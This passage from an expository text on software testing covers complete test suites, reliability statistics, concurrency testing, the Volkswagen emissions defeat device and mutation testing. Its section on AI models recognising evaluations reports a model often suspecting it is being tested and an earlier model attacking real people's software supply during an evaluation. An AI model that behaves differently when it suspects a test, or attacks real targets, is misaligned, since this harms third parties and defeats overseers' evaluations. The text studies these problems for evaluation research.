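states. For the gate this comes to 3 · 2^k − 1. With k = 2, the usual guarantee covers gates with up to four states, while the new domain includes gates with up to eleven. Vaandrager and Melse give a larger example, a model of the FreeBSD operating system's software for internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. For k = 2, the usual domain stops at 57 states and theirs includes machines with up to 9,309.

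The larger guarantee requires no new tests, because Vaandrager and Melse prove that two established methods, Wp and HSI, already produce k-A-complete suites. Both work like the W-method but use fewer distinguishing sequences. The Wp-method applies all of W after extensions of up to k inputs. After extensions of k + 1 inputs, it applies only the sequences that separate the expected state from the others. The HSI-method uses each state's own set of distinguishing sequences throughout, and the sets of any two states must share a sequence that separates them. The result also covers the W-method, which is a special case of Wp. For the gate, all three methods can use run as their only distinguishing sequence, which gives the same 3 · 2^k tests.

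Three other methods, H, SPY and SPYH, do not always produce k-A-complete suites, although their suites are complete for the usual domain. One counterexample uses a turnstile that stays locked until somebody inserts a coin. The SPYH-method produces five tests for it, which expose every faulty turnstile with up to three states. But Vaandrager and Melse found a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the known ones, that passes all five tests. It responds incorrectly to the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

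Translated to the gate, with approve for coin and run for push, the W-method's six tests for one extra state include "approve, run, approve, run" and "run, approve, run". The SPYH suite is smaller because it replaces these two with a single test, "run, approve, run, approve, run". This works if a refused run leaves the gate's state unchanged. But a faulty gate might change state when it refuses an initial run, and work correctly from then on. Without that refusal, it ignores an approval given directly after the first execution. Such a gate can have as few as five states. It passes all five SPYH tests but fails "approve, run, approve, run".

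The larger domain is little help with the gate that opens after 20 refusals. Its last locked state is 20 inputs away from the start, and no access sequence gets any closer to it. So k has to be 20, and the suite still has 3.1 million tests. With k = 2, twelve tests detect faults in gates with up to eleven states, provided every state is nearby. That covers a flag that the program sets wrongly after an unusual pair of inputs, but not a slow counter.

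Vaandrager and Melse leave open the question of how often faults in real products are of the nearby kind. They mention experiments in which Hübner, Huang and Peleska planted faults in two realistic control programs, a train's speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W- and Wp-methods detected significantly more faults than conventional random testing, even when the faulty program was outside the fault domain. That is a good reason to use such suites, but a pass doesn't prove anything about untested sequences when the program is outside the domain.

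### Guarantees for safety violations only

A safety engineer may not need a proof that the implementation matches the specification in every respect. For example, the invariant still holds if the gate refuses an approved action. In *Safety-Complete Test Suites* (2017), Huang and Peleska order the possible outputs by how safe they are. A wrong output is a safety violation only if it is less safe than the output the specification requires. For the gate, "refused" is safer than "executed", so executing a run in Locked is a safety violation, while refusing a run in Approved is only an error.

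Their theorem has the same form as the one behind the W-method. If the implementation has at most m states and passes the suite, it never commits a safety violation on an input sequence of any length. The suite may miss errors that do not affect safety. Any reduction in its size comes from the distinguishing sequences, because there are fewer pairs of states to tell apart when some states differ only in ways irrelevant to safety. The suite is substantially smaller than the Wp-method's in certain situations, which the tester can identify from the specification beforehand.

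Huang and Peleska later generalised the idea to individual requirements. Each requirement specifies which outputs are acceptable for a given input in a given state. They tried this on the controller for the "fasten seat belt" and "return to seat" signs in an aircraft cabin, which has 24 states and nine inputs. One requirement is that when the cabin loses pressure, the seat belt signs must come on and the return-to-seat signs in the lavatories must go off, so that passengers there are not encouraged to leave. A broader requirement covers all safety-relevant outputs and the pilot's manual switch.

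| Extra states allowed | Full equivalence | Pressure loss only | All safety-relevant outputs and manual switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 | 193 | 337 |
| 1 | 4,069 | 1,737 | 3,035 |
| 2 | 35,325 | 15,633 | 27,327 |

The figures for full equivalence come from the H-method. Testing only for pressure loss takes fewer than half as many tests. But each extra state still multiplies the size of the suite by about nine, the number of inputs, because the tester has to try every input sequence up to length m − n + 1. For the approval gate, the same restriction would not merge any states, because the refusal in Locked, the only response that matters for safety, also distinguishes the two states.

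The guarantee can also depend on whether the tester tolerates deviations from the specification that don't affect safety. Huang and Peleska show this with a three-state example. Four tests are enough if the tester fails an implementation for any deviation. If the tester tolerates harmless ones, an implementation that violates the safety requirement can pass the same four tests. This is because a harmless wrong output can be the only visible sign that the machine is in the wrong state, from which it will later do something unsafe. They needed 16 tests to tolerate harmless deviations and still catch every violation. A fail in the four-test suite shows that the implementation deviates from the specification, but not necessarily in a way that affects safety.

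Real gates also receive data, such as a payment amount, and nobody can test every amount. *Exhaustive Property Oriented Model-based Testing With Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Krafczyk and Peleska) extends the approach to numerical inputs and to safety properties written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It also proves that the resulting suites never contain more tests than the H-method would need to check full equivalence.

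Krafczyk and Peleska's main example is an alarm that turns on when a sensor value exceeds 100 and stays on until the value drops below 90. The specification divides the sensor values into four classes: below 90, from 90 to just under 100, exactly 100, and above 100. The tester picks one value from each class, here 50, 95, 100 and 110. If the implementation has no extra states, ten input sequences are enough. At exactly 100 the specification allows the system either to issue a warning or not, so the tester has to repeat each sequence. Krafczyk and Peleska assume that every possible response appears within a known number of repetitions.

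The selection of four values also depends on the assumption that the fault domain contains only implementations whose conditions, including the faulty ones, appear on a list that the tester draws up in advance, much like the list of mutants in mutation testing. If the list includes "above 95" as a faulty version of "above 100", the tester adds values to detect it. If a program misbehaves only at 103.7 and the list contains no such condition, the suite can miss the fault. It can likewise miss the fault in a payment gate that checks every amount correctly except 6,250 euros.

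Krafczyk and Peleska acknowledge that in practice it is often impossible to tell from the outside whether an implementation belongs to the fault domain. Somebody would have to analyse the code to be certain.

### An agent monitor tested on every short sequence

Developers of controls for AI agents have begun to use exhaustive testing on a small scale. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a program that passes an agent's planned actions to one or more monitors and can block an action before it takes effect. One monitor guards an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may repair a system only if an approval was completed at most six steps earlier and a checkpoint (a saved state to return to) was completed at most three steps earlier. It must not send out reports that contain secrets.

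Ferrando reduced the agent's behaviour to six kinds of event: a completed approval, a completed checkpoint, a neutral step, an attempted repair, an attempt to send a public report and an attempt to send a secret one. Ferrando ran all 1,554 sequences of one to four such events (6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296) through the monitor and through a separately written program that evaluates the same rule. The two agreed after every event, in 5,910 comparisons. Ferrando describes the result as a check of short histories that does not prove anything about sequences of unlimited length.

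In a sequence of four events, a checkpoint or an approval can be at most three steps old when the agent attempts a repair, so neither can have expired. A monitor that ignored both time limits would therefore have produced the same 5,910 verdicts. A sequence needs at least five events to test an expired checkpoint and at least eight to test an expired approval. There are about two million sequences of up to eight events.

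Ferrando therefore tested the limits separately. These tests varied the age of the approval from one to eight steps and the age of the checkpoint from one to five. Two events cannot occur at the same step, so the tests excluded equal ages, leaving 35 cases. The monitor allowed the repair exactly when the approval was at most six steps old and the checkpoint at most three.

The W-method would have generated sequences of this length automatically. The rule's specification has a state in which the approval is five steps old and valid for only one more. Reaching that state takes six events. Even if the implementation is assumed to have no extra states, the method then adds one arbitrary event and an attempted repair, for a total of eight events.

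## What repeated tests show about the rate of failure

A complete suite depends on a limit to the number of extra states in the fault domain, and testers can seldom justify a small limit. They can instead estimate how often the gate executes without an approval, which is a weaker claim than showing that it never can. A random sample of ordinary use provides this estimate without any limit on the gate's internal states, but the sample must resemble real use, and the gate must behave the same way in testing and in real use.

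### The bound from tests without a failure

Suppose each test is a randomly chosen request, and the gate handles it wrongly with an unknown probability p. If the tests are independent, the probability that N of them all pass is (1 − p)^N. A gate with a large p is unlikely to get through many tests, so we can look for the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

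Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

After N tests without a failure, the tester can report with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/N.

| Bound on the failure probability | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

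The 95 percent means that a gate that mishandles at least one request in a thousand would fail at least one of the 2,995 tests in at least 95 percent of test campaigns. The probability that this particular gate has a lower failure rate is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely a bad gate was before the tests.

A bound of one in a thousand is also modest. If the gate handles 10,000 payments a day, it could let through ten unauthorised payments daily, or never let through any, and still be within the bound.

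A single failure raises the number of tests needed to reach the same bound to 4,742. If a programmer then repairs the fault, the earlier tests were of a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time again.

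To estimate how often a gate fails in use, testers also have to make each test last as long as the gate will run between restarts. Otherwise the estimate leaves out slow faults, such as the one that opens the gate after its thousandth execution.

### One failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers state a failure rate per hour. If the rate λ is constant, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives a bound on λ of about 3/t. Civil aircraft have to stay below one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this requirement is not extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

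To support that figure by testing, one unit would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Ten thousand units running at the same time would need about 34 years, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing until the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Even then, a single observed failure would be a very poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

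Engineers have tried several ways around these numbers. One is to use reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program has become from the record of earlier failures and repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs and extrapolated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find just the last fault that had to be removed before the model predicted the required rate. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution.

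Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence at the required level by experiment. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not detect it, and the system would still fail far more often than calculated.

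Both papers acknowledge that the argument has limits. Butler and Finelli assume a system that receives ten inputs a second. A system that receives one input a day, and that a laboratory can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing. They add that such slow systems are rarely real-time systems, and that checking each answer usually takes longer than producing it. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, the natural measure is the probability of failure per demand. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let a safety assessment assume a probability lower than one in 10,000 for software. Demonstrating that figure takes 29,956 simulated emergencies, which a laboratory can manage. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a numerical estimate is possible in at least one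 meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all.

Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that much faster computers now let engineers simulate far more operation than they could in 1990. They think this shifts the doubt to the equipment that runs the tests and the program that decides whether each result is correct. They also reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

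Because testing can hardly demonstrate very low failure rates, standards for safety-related software have mostly relied on other requirements. The aviation rules that Littlewood and Strigini examined required good development practice instead of a numerical target for software errors, because the committee did not trust the available methods of estimating those errors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but says it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

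### How much prior evidence can add

The calculation so far assumes no knowledge of the gate before the first test, but people usually know something about it. For example, a gate with twenty lines of code deserves more trust than one with two million. Bayesian statistics expresses such knowledge as a prior probability and updates it with the test results.

Suppose an engineer believes with probability θ that the gate is faultless, and that otherwise it mishandles one request in a thousand. After N tests without a failure, the probability that the gate is faulty is

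(1 − θ) · 0.999^N / (θ + (1 − θ) · 0.999^N).

The number of tests that brings this below 5 percent depends heavily on θ.

| Prior probability that the gate is faultless | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5,140 |
| 50 percent | 2,943 |
| 90 percent | 747 |
| 95 percent | none |

An engineer who starts out 90 percent confident that the gate has no fault therefore needs three quarters fewer tests. But this reduction also depends on the assumed failure rate of a faulty gate. If a faulty gate fails once in a million requests instead of once in a thousand, 747 clean tests leave the probability of a fault almost unchanged at 10 percent.

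Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong a prior belief has to be when the target is high. They began with an observer who knows as little as possible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should expect a further t hours without one with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run without failure for some period, the chance that it will run without failure for another period of the same length is 50 percent. An observer would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another billion.

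They then asked what an observer must believe before a thousand-hour test to conclude from it that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without a failure. In one of their solutions, the observer already puts that chance at 45.8 percent before the test begins, and the test raises it to 50 percent. Nearly all the final confidence therefore comes from the observer's prior belief, which somebody has to justify by other means.

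A developer's record is one possible source of evidence. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next product will also be sufficiently reliable. After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, so there is a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short. They consider this optimistic because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and software engineering has no accepted measure of similarity. They find that combining a good record with a long test without failures improves confidence, but not dramatically.

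Later work by the same school tries to make prior knowledge more useful without overstating it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The method needs only a few statements of prior belief and draws the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. They find that road tests alone would require an infeasible number of miles, but that knowledge from before the tests can substantially reduce that number if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers programs simple enough to be free of faults and models how failure-free operation should change the probability that a program will never fail in a given environment. This suits a claim such as the gate's invariant better than a failure rate does,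 though the result is still a probability.

A buyer can also start by requiring confidence over a shorter period. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without one, but a 91 percent chance of running another hundred. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives a mathematical basis for the common practice of starting with limited use. The aim is moderate confidence that accidents are improbable in early operation. This suits a company that can begin with small payments, as long as it could tolerate one failure at that stage.

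### Random schedules for concurrency faults

Repeating a test does little to expose faults that depend on timing if the timing hardly varies. Suppose two requests reach the gate together after a single approval. Each runs in its own thread, a sequence of instructions that the computer can interrupt at any point. If both threads check the state before either sets it back to Locked, both requests execute. On a quiet test machine, the first thread may finish before the second begins in nearly every run, so a thousand repetitions would reveal little more than a single run.

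Burckhardt, Kothari, Musuvathi and Nagarakatte (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, let the tester control the timing. Their scheduler works as follows:

1. It gives each of the program's n threads a random priority and always runs the thread with the highest priority among those that can proceed.
2. It picks d − 1 steps at random from the k steps of the run. When the program reaches one of them, the scheduler moves the current thread to a lower priority than all the starting ones.

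The number d is the depth of the faults that the tester is looking for, meaning the smallest number of ordering conditions that is enough to trigger the fault. The double execution has depth two: each thread's check must come before the other thread's relocking. If the program has a fault of depth d that the given test input can trigger, one run exposes it with a probability of at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1)).

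The factor n arises because one particular thread may have to start with the lowest priority, which happens with probability 1/n. Each of the d − 1 priority changes may have to fall on one particular step, which happens with probability 1/k.

For a program with four threads and 1,000 steps, a run has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of exposing a fault of depth two. By the earlier calculation, if such a fault exists, 11,982 runs have at least a 95 percent chance of exposing it. A fault of depth three needs about twelve million runs for the same chance. Burckhardt and colleagues suggest that many concurrency faults in practice are shallow, and their scheduler found previously unknown ones in large production programs.

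This guarantee holds even if timing in the laboratory differs from timing in use, because the tester supplies the randomness. But it doesn't estimate how often customers will encounter the fault. It covers one test input at a time and only faults up to the chosen depth, a restriction similar to a limit on extra states.

### Inputs that an adversary chooses

The 3/N bound applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

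A small mismatch between the tests and real use can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1 percent of real use, such as payments in a foreign currency. The gate may mishandle all such requests, so after 2,995 clean tests the bound for real use is about 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. More tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 1 percent.

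A failure rate estimated from honest use can be completely wrong when an adversary chooses the inputs. The payment gate described earlier checks every amount correctly except 6,250 euros. If one honest payment in a million is for exactly that amount, a campaign of 2,995 random honest payments has a 0.3 percent chance of including one. The tester reports a failure probability below one in a thousand, which is true for honest customers. But a thief who discovers the amount will enter only that amount, and the gate will fail every time.

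The safety of a product under attack depends on whether a harmful input exists and how hard it is to find. Companies hire people to attack their products, and these attempts are also a sample. If 300 attempts all fail, the 3/N bound puts the success rate of such attempts below about 1 percent. But an attacker with a 1 percent chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. The bound also assumes that each real attempt resembles a randomly chosen attempt by the hired testers, and a real attacker may have more time, more knowledge or better tools.

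### Products that behave differently under test

The tested product also has to be the same as the product in use, and the two can differ without any bad intent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind established methods about what is being tested. All eight are weaker for AI agents, which are programs that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. For example, an agent that keeps a memory can change from one week to the next even if nobody has announced a change, so clean tests in March do not bound its failure rate in June. Richard and colleagues propose making narrower claims and giving evidence an expiry date.

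Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product built to behave differently when tested. In 2014 Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. They used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on public roads. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

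| Car | Laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | below the limit | at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads |

The third car's results made it hard to blame the instruments or the roads. Volkswagen at first cited technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars in December 2014, but regulators still measured high emissions afterwards. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars from the model years 2009 to 2015. According to the agency, the software detected the test from the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.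 Outside the test it reduced the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen said about eleven million cars were affected worldwide.

A regulator who had repeated the laboratory test 2,995 times without a failure could have correctly concluded that a car fails it less than once in a thousand times. But that result would not have shown what the same car emitted on the road. The test procedure specified the car's speed second by second, and the steering wheel never moved. The emissions depended on both. Measurements in ordinary traffic revealed the difference, and since September 2017 the European Union has required them before it approves new types of car.

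### AI models that recognise evaluations

Evaluators of AI models face the same difficulty, even if nobody has programmed a switch. In an alignment evaluation, they test in an artificial situation whether a model acts as its developer intends. Models learn from text that includes material about such tests, so they may notice that a situation looks staged.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model before its release. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The results could still be a fair sample of the model's conduct if it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, or if it behaved the same whether or not it suspected one.

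If a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, fewer scenarios show how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose evaluators run 3,000 scenarios without a violation, and the model writes that it suspects a test in 96 percent of them. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1 percent across all the scenarios, but about 2.5 percent for the 120 in which the model expressed no suspicion. Even 2.5 percent may be too low, because those 120 scenarios are not a random selection and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

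Anthropic has looked for such unspoken awareness by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, summarises the results from the company's documentation for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 percent. The 43 percent and AISI's 96 percent measure different things, since a model may consider that it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway. According to cheema, an estimate of the direction and size of the effect is missing. Without one, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the measured rate of bad behaviour upwards, or by how much.

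A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people through their software supply, although they had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If evaluators excluded these failures because of a justification that may be false, the measured failure rate would be too low.

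By Bayes' rule, passed tests raise the odds that a model is well behaved only to the extent that a badly behaved model would have been more likely to fail them. If a badly behaved model would recognise every test and behave well in it, a thousand passes would not change the odds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses more than test results to argue that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. It also draws on experience with earlier models, how the current ones were trained, and an alignment assessment. The appeal to earlier models is an argument from a developer's record and has the weakness that Littlewood and Strigini identified: the new model may differ from the old ones in a way that matters. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

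In October the evaluation group METR published its judgement of that case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and this reason weakens as models become more capable.

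## Mutation testing as a measure of what a suite detects

Mutation testing measures how many deliberately planted faults a test suite detects. Testers make a small change to a working program, run the suite and see whether any test fails, then repeat this with hundreds or thousands of different changes. They plant the faults themselves because nobody can measure how likely a suite is to expose an unknown one. The result describes the suite, unlike a failure rate, which describes the product.

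### The procedure and the score

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. Tools usually produce mutants mechanically with mutation operators, which are rules such as "replace > with >=", "negate a condition" or "delete a statement". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the suite on the original program and make sure that every test passes.
2. Apply the operators throughout the program to produce the mutants, each with a single change.
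3. Run the suite on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the mutant, or "killed" it in testers' jargon. Otherwise the mutant survives.
4. Examine the survivors and set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original for every input.

If M is the number of mutants, E the number of equivalent ones and D the number that the suite detects, then

mutation score = D / (M − E).

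Suppose the gate's program has a statement that sets the state to Locked after a refused run, when the gate is already Locked. A mutant without that statement behaves the same as the original program, so no test can detect it, and it should not count as a failure of the suite.

The hardest step is identifying equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. If a suite detects 85 of 100 mutants, its score lies anywhere between 85 and 100 percent, depending on how many of the 15 survivors are equivalent. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), a study of how tests obtain their expected results, exhaustively determines which survivors are equivalent for only two of its four modules. It reports the scores under two conventions without justifying either.

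A conformance laboratory seldom has the vendor's source code to mutate. The suite's writers can mutate a reference implementation or a model instead, but the score then measures how well the suite detects faults in that substitute, and the vendor's program may be built quite differently.

### Mutants of the approval gate

The table shows which tests detect three mutants of the gate. One executes a run without an approval, one never uses up an approval, and one ignores approvals altogether.

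| Mutant | run | approve, run | approve, run, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes a run in Locked | detected | passes | detected |
| Never returns to Locked | passes | passes | detected |
| Ignores approvals | passes | detected | detected |

The two obvious tests, run and approve-run, detect two of the three mutants, for a score of 67 percent. The surviving mutant reveals a missing test, approve-run-run, and adding it raises the score to 100 percent.

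The added test, approve-run-run, detects all three mutants by itself, so a tester who wanted the shortest suite with a perfect score would discard the other two tests. The shortened suite would miss a gate that wrongly starts in Approved, which the discarded test with a single run would have exposed.

The score also depends on which mutants are listed. The gate's table has six entries that a mutation operator could change, leaving aside the response to approve: the next state in each of the four rows, and the response to run in two of them. The mutants above change three of these entries. Changing the others gives a gate that refuses an approved run, a gate that opens after refusing a run, and a gate in which a second approval cancels the first. Our three tests detect only the first, so the same suite's score drops back to 67 percent. The two survivors count equally in the score, but only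 one is dangerous. It lets anyone get an action executed by sending run twice, while the other refuses an action that somebody has approved twice.

A suite with a perfect mutation score is complete for the fault domain consisting of the original program and the listed mutants, but the score guarantees nothing about any other program.

### Two hypotheses about programmers' mistakes

Testers hope that a suite with a good mutation score will also detect faults that are not among the mutants. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed mutation testing on the basis of two hypotheses. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so most faults are small. The coupling effect is that tests that find simple faults often also find much more complex ones.

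Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, turned the first hypothesis into a formal condition. For a program P that should compute a function f, they look for a finite set of test inputs D such that, if P is not "pathological" and P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P computes f for all inputs. A program is not pathological if it was written by a competent programmer who understood the task well. The requirement that P not be pathological has the same role as the limit on the number of states in the W-method, but it describes the programmer, so a laboratory cannot check it by examining the product.

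We can test the coupling effect on the gate by trying every possible table. The single test "approve, approve, run, run, run" detects all six mutants that change one entry. The six entries can be filled in 64 ways, 63 of them wrong, and the test detects 60 of the wrong ones. The coupling effect therefore holds for most of the more complex faults. But the three wrong gates that pass the test would all execute a run sent as the first command, before any approval.

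These three differ from the correct table in five or six of its six entries, but one of them is the gate that starts in Approved, which in a real program could be a single wrong word. Whether a fault looks small enough to be a competent programmer's mistake therefore depends on how the program is written.

The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure real faults. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, took 397 fixed bugs from five Java projects and searched for a sequence of mutations that would turn each corrected file back into the buggy one. With the eleven default operators of Pitest, a common mutation tool, they fully recreated only 14 bugs. Five additional operators raised this to 27. They partly recreated many more, usually making between half and three quarters of the necessary changes. By doubling the number of mutations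 in these partial cases, they estimated that 40 percent of the bugs would need at most four mutations and 80 percent at most twenty.

Stein and colleagues conclude that programmers are nearly right most of the time, but that the standard mutation operators imitate their mistakes poorly. An earlier study by Gopinath and colleagues, covering more than 4,000 projects, counted the changed words and symbols in bug fixes and concluded against the hypothesis that programmers are nearly right. The two studies differ on how large a "small" fault may be, but neither supports the idea that a typical bug looks like a single mutation.

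### Mutants compared with real faults

A mutant can be useful without resembling a real fault, provided that the tests that detect the mutant also detect real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) reported that mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults, but all the real faults they studied came from a single C program.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared two suites that differed only in the test that exposes the fault. If this test also detected a mutant that the rest of the suite missed, they counted the fault as coupled to a mutant.

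By this measure, 73 percent of the faults were coupled to mutants, and another 10 percent would have required new or stronger operators. The remaining 17 percent, or 63 faults, matched no mutant that any obvious operator could produce. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and in seven, the program contained code that should not have been there. The others included numerical overflows and calls to a similar but wrong function.

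The 73 percent figure also overstates the strength of the coupling. Of the tests that exposed a fault without executing any new lines of code, 40 percent detected no additional mutants and 45 percent detected one to three. A suite can therefore become able to detect a serious fault while its mutation score barely changes.

Just and colleagues also found that suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues objected that a larger suite tends to do better on both measures because it has more tests. They used 231 faults from Java programs and 68 from C programs, and drew thousands of random suites for each. Most correlations between the mutation score and detection of the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but the correlations fell to roughly 0.05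 to 0.20 when all the suites were the same size.

One reason is that, for any given fault, fewer than 1 percent of the mutants behaved like it. If a suite detects 990 of a program's 1,000 mutants, it scores 99 percent, but the ten it misses may include every mutant that resembles the fault.

Suites with the highest mutation scores were still better at detecting some faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of suites with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top-scoring suites improved fault detection by an average of 11 percent for the Java faults and 46 percent for the C faults. There was no significant improvement for 93 of the Java faults and nine of the C faults. Mutants are therefore more useful for improving a suite than for predicting how many real faults it will find.

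Language models now write many tests, and the findings for these tests are partly different. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the comparison with about 101,000 tests that eleven models had written for 318 Java methods. They found little evidence that suite size explains the correlations. When the code given to the models was correct, the mutation score was useful for comparing one model's tests with another's, even among suites of the same size.

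Some researchers consider mutation analysis inapplicable when the code may already contain the bug. The procedure requires a suite that passes on the original program. A test that exposes an existing bug fails on that program, so the tester has to remove it before computing the score, even though it may be the best test in the suite.

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, is an even weaker guide. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100 percent nearly everywhere while mutation scores varied, and the correlation between the two was 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have lower scores, possibly because the models write more tests for classes that are harder to test. A test that sends approve and run to the gate without checking the response executes the relevant code but detects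 almost no faults except those that cause a crash.

### Surviving mutants as requests for tests

Google shows developers surviving mutants during code review as suggestions for tests, instead of calculating mutation scores for them. The system mutates only changed lines that existing tests execute, creates at most one mutant per line and shows at most seven per file. It also suppresses mutants that are unlikely to lead to a worthwhile test, such as changes to logging statements.

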